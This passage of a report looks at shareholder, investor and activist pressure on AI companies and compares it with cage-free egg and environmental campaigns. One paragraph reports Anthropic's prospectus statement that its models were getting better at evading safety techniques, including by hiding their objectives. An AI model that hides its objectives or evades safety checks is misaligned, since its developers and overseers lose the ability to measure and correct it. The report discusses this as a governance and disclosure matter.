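| Microsoft, 2024 | National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group | Report on the risks of using data improperly to train AI | About 36% | Opposed it |
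| Alphabet, 2025 and 2026 | National Legal and Policy Center | The same | 12.3%, then 12.2% | Said its existing rules on AI and data were enough |
| Meta, 2025 and 2026 | National Legal and Policy Center | The same | 9.9%, then 10.2% | No change reported |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Vancity, a Canadian investment manager | Report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | Said its AI principles already dealt with them |
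| Alphabet, 2026 | SHARE, for the United Church of Canada's pension plan | Make the board's audit committee responsible for AI | 3.7% | Pointed to a risk committee it had created in October 2025 |
| Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, 2026 | Trillium, an investment manager, at Alphabet | Explain how they will keep their climate promises as data centres use more energy | 7.3%, 18.4% and 6.9% | Said they already disclosed enough |

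Support for shareholder proposals in general was also falling. Fenwick's *2025 Proxy Results* (2025) reports that it fell from 20.4% in 2024 to 18% in 2025 at the 150 largest public companies in Silicon Valley. But support for AI proposals fell much further, so a general loss of interest cannot fully explain the drop. Glass Lewis thinks investors are reluctant to overrule a board unless the sponsor has found a clear problem and a sensible remedy. Amazon shareholders cast almost no votes for a proposal to create a workers' advisory council on AI.

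The proposals on data centres concerned the companies' existing climate commitments. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that Andrea Ranger of Trillium argued the AI race was leading the companies to undermine those commitments. The proposal at Amazon received more support than any other AI proposal at the three companies that year, though slightly less than the 20.1% it had received there in 2025.

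In 2025 more than 60 Microsoft shareholders asked for a report on how well the company prevents customers from using its AI and cloud services to abuse human rights, citing the Israeli military's use of them. Shareholders rejected the request that December. By then Microsoft had cut off some services to Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, after an investigation by The Guardian.

*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings, credits only the audit committee proposal with changing anything, because Alphabet created its new risk committee before the vote. However, the analysis offers no evidence that the proposal led to the committee's creation, and the committee already existed about eight months before the vote.

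### Winning most outside votes and losing

Founders' voting control makes these votes harder to win. Alphabet's Class A shares have one vote each, its Class B shares have ten, and its Class C shares have none. Insiders own nearly all the Class B shares, which make up 6.9% of the company's shares but carry 58.9% of the votes. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who founded Google, together control about 53% of the votes. Founder control at Meta is 60.8%, according to Glass Lewis.

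In June 2026 Alphabet's shareholders voted on a proposal to give every share one vote. The result excluding insiders can be estimated as follows:

1. The proposal received 3.85 billion of the 12.37 billion votes cast, or 31.1%.
2. Class B shares carry 8.36 billion votes. Assume that their owners cast all of them against the proposal.
3. Without those votes, 4.01 billion remain, of which 3.85 billion were in favour. That is about 96%.

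The estimate depends on the second step because Alphabet does not publish results by share class. But the proposal could not have passed against the insiders' opposition even if every Class A shareholder had supported it, because Class A shares carry only 41.1% of all votes.

Most outside investors also opposed the AI proposals, though, so founders' control does not explain why those proposals failed. The same calculation gives the data proposal about 38% of outside votes, the misinformation proposal 29% and the audit committee proposal 12%. The climate proposal rises to about 23%, close to the 18.4% at Amazon, where all shares have equal votes. Insiders' votes therefore account for most of the gap in the official results, which make Alphabet's investors look much less interested in the issue than Amazon's.

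### The SEC steps back

Companies that wanted to leave out a shareholder proposal used to ask the SEC's staff whether it would object. On 17 November 2025, the staff stopped answering most of these requests for the season that ran to September 2026 (Goldberg, Hooper and colleagues, 2025, *SEC Staff Narrows Review of Rule 14a-8 No-Action Requests*).

Amazon's ballot shows the likely effect. In 2025 the company tried to exclude 12 proposals. SEC staff agreed with it on five, sponsors withdrew three, and four went to a vote. In 2026 Amazon tried to exclude seven, and none went to a vote. Some may have deserved exclusion, but their sponsors could no longer get a ruling from the staff and would have had to sue. Alphabet tried to exclude only one proposal and Meta none, so there was no general rush to exclude proposals.

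The SEC then went much further, proposing on 16 September 2026 to abolish Rule 14a-8 and leave shareholder proposals to state law and companies' own rules. Its fact sheet, *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026), argued that the rule exceeds the agency's legal authority and has kept states from developing their own rules. But no state currently requires a company to publish shareholders' proposals, according to the Pulitzer Center's *U.S. Regulator Proposes Another Blow to Corporate Transparency*. On 1 December opponents were still preparing to lobby Congress against the change, using talking points from McRitchie's *Lobby Day* (2026).

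If the SEC goes ahead, boards could keep most AI proposals out of their proxy materials. Few of those proposals would have passed, but campaigners would lose the board's written answer, a public count of shareholder support, and the chance to offer to withdraw a proposal in private talks.

### Who could press OpenAI and Anthropic

None of this applied to OpenAI or Anthropic while they were private. Large investors had the most financial leverage because both companies needed enormous amounts of money. In the best-documented cases of investor pressure on OpenAI, including SoftBank's over the restructuring, investors pushed for fewer restrictions.

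Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, signed an open letter in March 2023 that called on all AI developers to pause training their most powerful models. Anthropic did not pause. Other investors may have raised safety concerns privately, but outsiders have no record of any votes or replies.

### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic designed its shares so that the public could buy a large part of the company without controlling it. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the votes work like this:

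- The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, elects and can remove a majority of the directors.
- A company belonging to the seven founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the remaining directors.
- The Class A shares on public sale have one vote each.
- Shares held mainly by business partners have no vote, and a special class for employees votes only on a few matters.

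A safety proposal could therefore win every vote except the founders' and still fail with 49.9% of the vote. The founders' share carries no right to profits, so they could sell their other shares and keep control.

This makes the trustees a more promising target for campaigners than the annual meeting. They choose most of the board, and the trust exists to help Anthropic balance profit with its public purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. But Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. The legal scholar Jesse Fried, who is more sceptical of such arrangements, told Fortune (2026) that guardians appointed to protect a company's mission seem to have made AI less safe overall.

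In the prospectus, Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also said that its models were getting better at evading some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that it might become less able to measure whether they were aligned. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover a catastrophe. Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic still played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety.

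Protesters gathered in New York and San Francisco when Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. Outside the Nasdaq in New York, climate and left-wing groups objected to Anthropic's military work and warned that index funds would expose workers' pensions to an AI bubble. Police arrested at least four people who tried to block the entrance, according to *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic's IPO* (Wilkins, 2026). More than 100 people demonstrated at Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters, where the group Stop AI called for a ban on AI systems that improve themselves. Police arrested four people there, including Guido Reichstadter, who had gone on hunger strike outside Anthropic the year before (Pho, 2026, *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*).

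The protests came too late to affect the sale because investors had already committed their money. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the shares closed at $88.91 on the second day, above the offer price of $83. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a concurrent private sale, so it will not need to raise more money from reluctant investors soon.

### OpenAI waits

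On 11 September, three days after Jacob Coxon resigned, Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026. He said it would be "an ill-advised moment" "given everything happening with safety" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*).

Public alarm may have led OpenAI to delay its listing, but money is at least as good an explanation. The delay looked like a concession to EyesOnOpenAI, which had asked the SEC in July to pause the listing. However, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported that OpenAI was already considering a delay in June, when Altman was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion. By December OpenAI had also cut its private fundraising target from $30 billion to $20 billion because investors showed less interest than it expected, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising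 Continues* (2026). Anthropic faced the same alarm and listed ten weeks later.

### New leverage or more pressure for profit?

A listed company must regularly disclose its finances and major risks, and investors can sue if it misleads them about something important. If Anthropic hid a serious safety failure and its share price fell when the truth came out, it could face a large claim. This gives executives a reason to be honest about safety, but not necessarily to act safely. A frank warning can even protect the company, because investors who knew about a risk will struggle to argue that Anthropic deceived them. The law also mainly covers losses to investors. Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else.

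Listing also makes it easier to bring another kind of lawsuit, which may suit campaigners better. Under Delaware law, shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation for failing to balance profit with its public purpose, but at a private company they need 2% of the shares. At Anthropic's valuation of about $1.5 trillion, reported by Malen (2026) in *Photos*, that would be $30 billion. At a listed company, $2 million of shares is enough, and investors can combine their holdings to reach it, so a few sympathetic funds could easily afford to bring a case. Winning would be much harder, because courts generally accept a balance struck by informed directors with no personal stake in the decision, unless no sensible person would have approved it.

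Despite these modest gains, Anthropic now has more people to disappoint if it slows down. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that the company has committed to $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a plan to have AI improve AI, and thinks Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Most of this pressure existed before the listing, but a daily share price lets employees who own shares see what caution costs them.

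Public shareholders cannot force the founders to put profit first, because the 50.1% vote that defeats a safety proposal also defeats one from investors who want faster growth. Whether Anthropic accepts lower profits for safety therefore still depends mainly on its founders and the trust.

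## Cage-free egg campaigns

Animal welfare groups have spent about twenty years pressing food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. AI campaigners cite this work more often than any other precedent, and it offers evidence about whether companies keep their promises, which most AI campaigns are too recent to provide. Thousands of food companies promised to stop, and nearly half of American hens now live outside cages. But many large buyers missed their 2025 deadlines, and some have dropped the promise.

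A battery cage gives each hen less space than a sheet of paper, so she cannot spread her wings. Cage-free hens have room to do this, although many still live indoors in large barns. According to Open Philanthropy, a research group called the Welfare Footprint Project estimates that moving hens out of cages cuts the time each spends in "disabling pain" by 64%. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving, paid for many of the campaigns, so it has a reason to think well of them.

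### From the first meeting to the pledge

Around 2015, most of the large American animal advocacy groups agreed for the first time to demand the same thing of companies, that they switch to buying only cage-free eggs by a fixed date. Open Philanthropy's *Why Are the US Corporate Cage-Free Campaigns Succeeding?* explains that several groups had previously asked companies for different things. Shoppers understand the demand immediately, and an inspector can see whether a barn contains cages.

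Campaigners first approach companies in private. In September 2016 Aaron Ross of The Humane League, an American group, met executives of the French supermarket chain Carrefour. He represented the Open Wing Alliance, an international coalition his group had founded that year. He told them that if Carrefour refused to go cage-free, protesters in chicken costumes would appear at its headquarters and shops, and advertisements and social media posts would tie its brand to animal cruelty. The two sides could not agree on a deadline that day. A few months later Carrefour promised to go entirely cage-free in France.

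Carrefour gave in before the campaign started, as companies usually do. Ross said the alliance wins the overwhelming majority of its pledges by negotiation. Activists whom Chelsea Woods interviewed about other campaigns mostly got token replies at the negotiation stage. Cage-free groups probably do better because their demand is cheap to meet and companies have seen them carry out their threats.

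When a company refuses, the groups start with petitions, comments on its Facebook page and videos of hens in its supply chain. They then protest outside its shops and buy advertisements around its headquarters. They have also used shareholder resolutions and letters from celebrities, including Brad Pitt, against the most stubborn companies.

One company's pledge helps campaigners win the next. France's other leading retailers followed Carrefour within months because none wanted to fall behind. In the United States, the groups targeted one sector at a time, starting with caterers, then fast food chains, food manufacturers and finally grocers, so that each company saw its direct competitors sign. McDonald's pledged in September 2015, and Taco Bell and Wendy's soon followed. Walmart pledged in 2016.

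The groups praise companies that agree. They have placed advertisements in trade magazines complimenting new policies and filed shareholder proposals thanking companies for their work on animal welfare. They then track the results. The Humane League's yearly report, the Eggsposé, lists companies in a "Hall of Fame" or a "Hall of Shame".

### Negotiators and protesters

Some groups mainly help companies, while others mainly threaten them. Compassion in World Farming connects companies with cage-free suppliers and gives awards to the best performers. For years, advocates also held annual multi-day sessions to help companies' food buyers write and carry out policies. A company pressured by The Humane League can therefore turn to a more agreeable group for practical help in complying.

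The same people can both threaten a company and negotiate with it. Ross wore a tailored suit and offered to negotiate with Carrefour while threatening it. L214, a French group, already had a relationship with the company, and its presence in the talks showed that the alliance could run a serious campaign in France.

The coalition also lets groups help with each other's campaigns. When The Humane League targets an international company, local members can protest wherever the company operates. A Turkish member worked with Carrefour's French offices to win a pledge from CarrefourSA, a large Turkish retailer.

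### How many promises companies kept

Over 3,400 companies have promised to use only cage-free eggs, according to Open Philanthropy's *A Case Study on Corporate Campaigns for Farm Animal Welfare* (2025). In September 2025, *Better for Animals*, a review by the donor advisory group Animal Charity Evaluators, counted only about 2,750 commitments, of which companies had carried out 1,400. The second count should have been higher than the first, since one company can make several commitments. The lower figure is safer to rely on.

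Companies fulfilled a much larger share of their early cage-free pledges than of their later ones. By February 2026 they had fulfilled 93% of the pledges due by 2024 but only 64% of those due by 2025, according to Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice*, an evidence review for animal advocates. The 64% includes the older pledges, so the rate for 2025 alone was lower. Animal Charity Evaluators counted 1,116 pledges due at the end of 2025. If about 1,200 others had earlier deadlines, companies had fulfilled about a third of the 2025 pledges.

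These percentages give a single hotel the same weight as Walmart, and they rely heavily on what companies report. The groups treat a pledge as fulfilled when the company announces that all its eggs are cage-free. They check its website and reports, ask a supplier, or look for an outside audit. Some pledges counted as fulfilled therefore do not reach verified conduct, the fourth of the five levels of concession.

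The share of hens outside cages is better evidence. About 6% of American hens were cage-free at the start of 2016, though some sources say 10% or more. The share reached 20% in June 2019 and 45% in May 2025. Ohlemeier reported in *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust* (2026) that it was nearly half by September 2026. The share in Europe has also grown, from 42% to 64%. Worldwide, only about 16% of hens are cage-free.

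### Delays and retreats

Walmart and Kroger were among the first large American companies to back away from their 2025 deadlines, and Target followed. Albertsons and Marriott quietly removed their promises to reach 100% cage-free eggs. Ahold Delhaize, which owns several American supermarket chains, postponed its deadline by seven years. A campaign later got the company to recommit to 2032, which Faunalytics counts as a success, but the company seems to have already chosen that date itself.

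More companies weakened or dropped their cage-free commitments in 2026. Unilever, one of the first to make such a commitment, said it would abandon its goal of using only cage-free eggs worldwide. In September Kraft Heinz limited its commitment to North America and Europe, and Sodexo has set a 2035 deadline for countries where supply is still developing, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Asia Left Behind* (2026), a campaigners' press release. According to the same release, the hotel group IHG reported that 99.2% of its American hotels complied in 2025, but none in Greater China did.

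Companies usually blame weak demand, high prices or short supply. Open Philanthropy's *Despite setbacks, battery cages are on the retreat* examined these explanations in mid-2025. At a Target in Chicago, the cheapest dozen cage-free eggs cost $4.69, which was $1.70 more than caged eggs. In Michigan, where the law bans the sale of caged eggs, Target sold a cage-free dozen for $2.99, the same price as caged eggs in Chicago. Cage-free eggs cost producers only about 19 cents more per dozen, so most of the difference in Chicago seems to have come from Target's own pricing. Short supply was also a weak excuse, since almost all the large egg producers in one survey expected no shortages of cage-free eggs or only brief ones.

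The campaigners have responded by escalating again. In *TELL CORPORATE EXECS*, The Humane League asks the public to write to executives at six companies it accuses of abandoning their cage-free pledges, including Unilever and the supermarket chain Aldi Süd. Enforcing old pledges has become a large part of the groups' work, and it uses money and staff that they could have put toward winning new ones.

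### What a dollar bought

The best-known estimate of the campaigns' value is in Rethink Priorities' *Corporate campaigns affect 9 to 120 years of chicken life per dollar*, by Saulius Šimčikas. It covers pledges that groups worldwide won between 2005 and 2018 for egg-laying hens and chickens raised for meat. A year "affected" is a year that a bird lives in better conditions, not an extra year of life.

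For hens, the calculation multiplies the number of birds by the share that companies actually move out of cages and by the number of years the change lasts, then divides by the cost. Šimčikas gave each input a range he was 90% confident contained the true value.

| Input for cage-free campaigns | Low | High | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hens covered by pledges that would otherwise be in cages | 240 million | 390 million | 1.6 |
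| Share that companies move out of cages | 48% | 84% | 1.8 |
| Years of effect | 4 | 36 | 9 |
| Cost | $36 million | $84 million | 2.3 |

The middle of each range gives a rough central estimate, using Šimčikas's own average of 15 for the years of effect:

1. Companies move 66% of 315 million hens out of cages, or about 208 million at any time.
2. Over 15 years that makes about 3.1 billion hen-years.
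3. At a cost of $60 million, each dollar affects about 52 hen-years.

The estimate runs from about 5 hen-years per dollar, with every input at its worst value, to about 330, with every input at its best. The inputs are unlikely to be all at their worst or all at their best, so the published range for hens is narrower, at 12 to 160. Including chickens raised for meat, for which the results are more uncertain, changes the range to 9 to 120.

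The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how long the campaigns' effect lasts. Changing only the assumed duration, from 4 years to 36, raises the central estimate from 14 hen-years per dollar to 125. The effect ends when a law would have freed the hens anyway, when the company closes, or when it goes back to caged eggs. Estimates of the duration are guesses about what would have happened without the campaigns, and better data on eggs will not settle them.

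The costs also leave out volunteers' time, campaigns for new laws and the later work of making companies comply, though they include undercover investigations of farms. Compassion in World Farming estimates that this later work accounts for half the total cost of a pledge, so including it would roughly halve the cost-effectiveness estimate.

Šimčikas expected companies to carry out between 33% and 85% of what they had promised for American hens, and events since then have been broadly consistent with that forecast. Faunalytics cites an estimate that 75% of the flock would have to be cage-free to satisfy every pledge. In early 2026, 46% of the flock was cage-free, about three-fifths of that target, though this was partly due to state laws. The researcher Capriati separately estimated that The Humane League's campaigns from 2015 to 2018 did about as much good per dollar as moving hens out of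 cages for 10 hen-years, according to the EA Forum's *Corporate animal welfare campaigns*.

Even by the low estimate, each dollar spent improved several years of a hen's life, which is why donors like these campaigns. But Šimčikas warned that his figures cover past spending and do not show what another dollar would achieve. The groups have already won over many of the companies that were easiest to persuade.

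### How much the campaigns caused

Animal Charity Evaluators has only moderate confidence in its favourable view of the campaigns. Most of the research concerns hens in the United States and, to a lesser extent, Western Europe. Some conclusions about when campaigns work come from theory and expert opinion. Faunalytics points out that nobody has a database showing which companies the groups targeted, when and how. Without one, researchers cannot properly compare targeted companies with similar untargeted ones.

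The evidence that campaigns caused the pledges is fairly strong. Many companies announced a pledge soon after a group targeted them, some in joint press releases with the campaigners. Few pledges came between 2011 and 2014, when the Humane Society of the United States had a truce with the egg industry and concentrated on pigs. After the truce collapsed in 2014, the groups returned to campaigning for hens, and many pledges followed.

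That timing may have another explanation. California's law requiring more space for hens took effect on 1 January 2015, and undercover films of egg farms made national news the same year. Food companies could see that producers would have to change. Open Philanthropy also acknowledged that much or all of the later success may have been inevitable once the first large companies had signed, which they did before it made its grants.

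The pledges' effect on hens is less clear. Faunalytics describes a study of 44 countries over 13 years, which found that each new pledge was associated with a rise of 0.035 percentage points in the cage-free share, or 3.5 points per 100 pledges, after accounting for laws. The study is better evidence than a few case histories, but the pledges may not have caused all of the rise, because shoppers may care more about hens in countries where companies make many pledges.

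Laws have caused much of the shift to cage-free eggs that companies failed to make themselves. Ten American states have banned battery cages or restricted the sale of caged eggs. At least 25% of the eggs used by Walmart, Kroger, Target and several other companies that missed their goals are cage-free, but Open Philanthropy thinks this may be mainly because of those laws. The European Union has banned battery cages since 2012, though it still allows larger "enriched" ones.

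Campaigns and laws are hard to separate because each helps the other. A company that has promised to go cage-free has less reason to oppose a ban, and a ban makes the promise cheaper to keep because competitors must comply too. But in 2025, Nevada suspended its ban for 120 days and Arizona postponed its own by seven years.

### The case for copying the model

In 2023 some people with experience in animal advocacy began to argue that AI safety groups should copy these campaigns. They also cited other pressure campaigns, such as those that had disrupted the supply of lethal injection drugs and those that had probably led Starbucks to buy Fair Trade coffee sooner.

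They also noted that AI safety had no permanent organisation with paid staff who would press particular companies for particular changes and escalate if they refused. It did have academic experts who advised governments and companies, and small protest groups that wanted a pause. They suggested that AI groups pay to borrow experienced campaigners from animal groups, because AI safety had more money than campaigning experience and animal groups had the opposite problem. The Midas Project now does some of the campaigning that they found missing.

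A campaigner who had left The Humane League to explore similar campaigns against AI companies had doubts about the idea, partly because of cost. He thought the companies in his former work gave in when they expected the campaign to cost them at least as much as the change. A food company can predict what cage-free eggs will cost, but an AI company that slows down may lose far more.

The other doubt was about the demand. An AI company can't promise outside audits until somebody decides what the audits test, who carries them out and which models they cover, and in 2023 nobody had. He feared that AI companies would avoid promises that others could hold them to and offer vague ones instead, as food companies like to do when they commit to caring about animal welfare.

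The animal groups' record supports this second doubt. Their main demand for chickens raised for meat, the Better Chicken Commitment, calls for more space, better housing, less painful slaughter, slower-growing breeds and outside checks. Companies had fulfilled only 6% of the pledges due by 2025, against 64% for cage-free eggs. The chicken campaign is newer, but its demand is also harder to explain to shoppers and to check. Cost alone does not explain the gap, since Faunalytics estimates that production costs rise by 6% to 22% for the chickens and at least 8% to 19% for the eggs.

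### Two demands for an AI company

A demand exact enough to check might read: "From 1 March 2027, the company will publish a safety report on each new model on the day the public can first use it. The report will name every outside organisation that tested the model, with the dates and the version each one tested." A demand that the company "release a model only when it is confident that the model is safe" would be too vague to check.

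| | Buy only cage-free eggs | Publish a safety report on release day | Release only safe models |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders check | Whether the suppliers' barns contain cages | The two dates, and the testers' own accounts | Nothing that both sides have agreed on |
| Who can check | Suppliers and auditors | Anyone for the dates, testers for the rest | An evaluator with deep access, at best |
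| Easiest excuse | Supply is too short | The model is "experimental" or not really new | The company was confident |
| What success means | Hens live outside cages | The public knows who tested the model and when | Very little without an agreed test |

The checkable demand is about as exact as "no cages", and campaigners could make it tighter. It should count previews as public use, and any model with a new name or version number as new, to rule out the excuses Google made for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI made for GPT-4.1. It should also require the company to let testers confirm or correct the report's statements about them.

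Cage-free pledges also had to be read carefully. In 2016 Target promised to change "pending available supply", which left it free to decide later that supply was insufficient. In 2026 the shop operator Lagardère Travel Retail announced that it had reached 100% cage-free eggs worldwide. In Asia, however, only 62% of its eggs were physically cage-free, and it covered the rest with credits that pay for cage-free eggs elsewhere, according to the Open Wing Alliance (2026). The coalition accepts such credits where supply is poor, though a shopper might not.

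The harder problem is that what outsiders can check differs from what campaigners want. Cages themselves harm hens, so removing them achieves much of the campaign's purpose, whereas a safety report only describes a danger. A company could publish a complete report on time and release the model despite alarming results. A demand for such reports would also miss models that a company uses only internally. So far, AI campaigners' exact demands mostly concern disclosure and access, while the demands that would make a model safer are still vague.

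Animal groups faced a similar problem when they wanted slower-growing chickens but did not yet know which breeds were best. They asked companies to promise to use whichever breeds an independent certifier approved after further research. An AI company could likewise promise to run the tests an independent body approves and to hold back any model that fails. Both the company and its critics would have to trust that body, and it would need enough access to check whether the company had run the tests properly. A certifier can make it possible to check whether a company has kept its promise, but that does not ensure the company will keep it. Many companies in Britain have given their chickens more space, for example, but switching to slower-growing breeds is the change they have resisted most.

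## Environmental campaigns against technology and energy companies

Environmental groups were pressing technology companies about their data centres more than a decade before AI made data centres a national political issue. They have also put pressure on a retailer to influence loggers, and investors concerned about the climate have won seats on an oil company's board. Enough time has passed since these campaigns to see which promises companies kept when doing so became expensive.

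### Facebook and coal

In January 2010 Facebook announced a data centre in Prineville, Oregon, where the local utility generated most of its power from coal. Greenpeace responded with a campaign called Unfriend Coal, run largely on Facebook. It wanted the company to stop using coal power by 2021, disclose its carbon footprint and lobby the government for clean energy, according to KQED's *Greenpeace Urges Facebook to “Unfriend Coal”* (2011). Greenpeace gave Facebook until Earth Day, 22 April 2011, to commit publicly.

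Greenpeace also compared Facebook with its rivals. In an April 2011 report card, it estimated that Facebook got 53.2% of its electricity from coal. SiliconANGLE's *Facebook "Friends" Renewable Energy* (2011) reports that Greenpeace gave the company an F for where it built data centres and a D for both transparency and efforts to cut emissions. TheBlaze (2011) reported coal figures of 54.5% for Apple, 34.7% for Google and 28.5% for Amazon. The lower figures for Google and Amazon made it hard for Facebook to argue that cleaner power was impractical.

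Facebook settled with Greenpeace on 15 December 2011, nearly eight months after the deadline. It adopted a goal of running entirely on clean and renewable energy and a policy of preferring data centre sites with access to it. Greenpeace ended the campaign the same day, saying in a press release that 700,000 people had joined it over two years (Common Dreams, *Facebook Commits to Clean Energy Future*, 2011). Mongabay (2011) noted that Facebook had not given a date for its goal or promised to drop coal. *Greenpeace declares victory over Facebook data centers* (Eco-Business) points out that the agreement included several things Facebook was already doing.

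Facebook then did more than it had promised. It set a target of 100% renewable electricity by 2020 and later said it had reached that target. Greenpeace kept publishing rankings, which let it check on companies without running a new campaign against each one. Amazon committed to 100% renewable electricity in November 2014, seven months after Greenpeace graded it poorly. But wind and solar power became much cheaper in those years, so these companies would probably have bought a lot of it without the campaigns.

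Facebook's parent company, Meta, has since moved back towards fossil fuels in its rush to build AI data centres. In August 2025 Louisiana regulators approved three new gas power plants to supply a huge Meta data centre. Meta buys enough renewable energy to match its yearly electricity use, but that energy is not necessarily generated where or when its data centres need it.

### Home Depot and the loggers

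Logging companies were hard to embarrass because few shoppers could name one, so the Rainforest Action Network targeted Home Depot, the world's largest retailer of wood, in its campaign to protect old-growth forests. The group says the chain controlled close to 10% of the world's lumber market.

The network's coalition, which included Greenpeace and the Sierra Club, held five national days of action between 1997 and 1999. Activists took over shop intercoms, led "dead rainforest tours" and hung a giant banner at Home Depot's headquarters, according to Multinational Monitor. They were angry partly because the company had not kept an earlier promise to environmentalists, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database. Investors joined in with a shareholder resolution that won 11% of the vote.

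Three months after that vote, in August 1999, Home Depot's chief executive, Arthur Blank, promised that the company would stop selling wood from "endangered areas" by the end of 2002. Home Depot also said it would absorb any added costs, Grist reported. Trillium Asset Management, which had co-filed the resolution, then met the company's managers every year to check on progress.

Lowe's, the second-largest chain, followed in 2000 and immediately banned wood from the Great Bear Rainforest in British Columbia, according to a campaign press release in GRRN's *Forests Victory with Lowe's*. Lowe's decision mattered because a logger can replace one lost customer more easily than several large ones. Pressure from wood buyers helped bring British Columbia's logging companies into talks with environmental groups, and in 2016 the province agreed to bar logging in 85% of the rainforest.

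Home Depot kept part of its promise. TTJ, a timber trade magazine, reported that the company cut its purchases of Indonesian lauan, a tropical hardwood, by 70% and bought its redwood from two companies committed to sustainable forestry, but refused to stop importing lauan altogether. In 2022 NRDC, an environmental group, complained that Home Depot's policy was still "firmly rooted in 1999" and left Canada's boreal forest exposed. A company can keep an old promise and still fall far short of what its critics now think necessary. With AI, this could happen within a year or two if a company promises to run particular tests and those tests become inadequate for its newer models.

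### Engine No. 1 at ExxonMobil

In December 2020 a new investment fund, Engine No. 1, wrote to ExxonMobil's board that the company had underperformed and had no credible strategy for a world that was cutting carbon emissions. The fund owned 0.02% of the company's shares, according to CHEManager's *Activist Investor Wins Seats on ExxonMobil Board* (2021). *The Campaign to Reenergize ExxonMobil* (Van Wert, 2021) recounts that the fund nominated four directors and that shareholders elected three of them in May 2021 over management's opposition.

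A fund that small could win only by persuading much larger ones, including BlackRock and Vanguard. Climate change was part of the fund's case, but Exxon's weak finances probably did as much to persuade the larger investors. Exxon had lost $22 billion in 2020, and MSCI, which researches companies for investors, pointed out that Exxon had issued more new debt that year than it paid out in dividends and share buybacks. MSCI also thought Exxon's board lacked expertise in its own industry.

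After the vote, Exxon set a goal of net-zero emissions from its own operations by 2050. Andrew Logan of Ceres, a network of investors concerned with climate change, told Sustainable Investor that the new directors had a material effect on a company that had refused for 20 years to set even a simple emissions target. But the goal leaves out the much larger emissions from customers burning Exxon's oil and gas.

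Exxon also expanded its drilling. In May 2024 it completed the $60 billion purchase of Pioneer Natural Resources, a rival oil producer. The three directors whom Engine No. 1 had put on the board supported the deal. *The Revolution That Wasn't* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2024) reports that Exxon's output in the Permian Basin, the largest American oil field, rose from 500,000 barrels a day at the time of the vote to 1.3 million. Exxon had also sued shareholders who proposed that it cut its customers' emissions faster, and it continued the lawsuit after they withdrew the proposal.

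Engine No. 1 won its shareholder vote at Exxon by arguing that a better climate strategy would make the company more valuable. When oil prices soared in 2022, drilling made Exxon more valuable, and the company had not promised the fund that it would produce less oil. Investors who press an AI company for caution by arguing that caution is profitable would face the same problem whenever speed was more profitable.

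### Climate pledges during the AI boom

Microsoft promised in 2020 that by 2030 it would remove more carbon from the air than it emits. Google later set a 2030 goal of halving its emissions from their 2019 level and removing the rest. But by the companies' own accounts, Google's emissions in 2024 were 51% above the 2019 level, and Microsoft's were about 23% above the 2020 level.

Data centres are a major reason, because building them takes steel, concrete and computer chips, whose manufacture causes emissions that clean electricity contracts do not remove. The pledges still had some effect. Google reported that emissions from its data centres' energy use fell 12% in 2024, while their electricity use rose 27%. Its total emissions would have been higher without large purchases of clean power.

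Neither company slowed its building programme to meet its goal. They did not have to abandon the goals, because the deadline was still years away and a company that is badly off course in 2024 can say it will catch up by 2030. Campaigners who win a distant deadline therefore need interim targets too, so that they can show a company has missed a commitment while it still has time to meet the final one.

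### The end of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance

In 2021, after years of campaigns against loans to fossil fuel companies, banks formed the Net-Zero Banking Alliance with the United Nations' support. Members pledged to align their lending with net-zero emissions by 2050. A joint pledge appeals to banks because each can turn away an oil company with less fear that a competitor will take the business. The alliance had nearly 150 members at its peak, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025).

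The large American banks began to leave the Net-Zero Banking Alliance after Donald Trump won the 2024 election. Some US lawmakers alleged that membership broke antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, according to Insurance Journal's *Net-Zero Banking Alliance Folds After Mass Exodus by Members* (2025). The alliance loosened its rules to keep the remaining banks, but more left, and on 3 October 2025 it announced that it was closing. Bloomberg's *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals* (2025) reports that a similar group for asset managers survived by dropping its requirement that members commit to net zero by 2050.

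Some banks kept their climate targets after leaving the alliance. Sierra Club's *US Banks Quit Climate Alliances and Targets* reports that Wells Fargo dropped its targets, while the other five largest American banks still had theirs. Singapore's three big banks also said they would continue with their plans, according to Singapore Law Watch (2025). But the Sierra Club judged the American banks' targets too weak to meet global climate goals, and the banks had kept financing new fossil fuel projects even as members.

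The banks' pledge came under attack when politics changed, and changes in Google's and Microsoft's businesses made their pledges harder to keep. The pledges were voluntary, so nobody could make the companies keep them. AI companies that agreed among themselves to slow down might face the same antitrust allegations as the banks, so the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* had good reason to ask the US government to take part.

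### Local opposition to data centres

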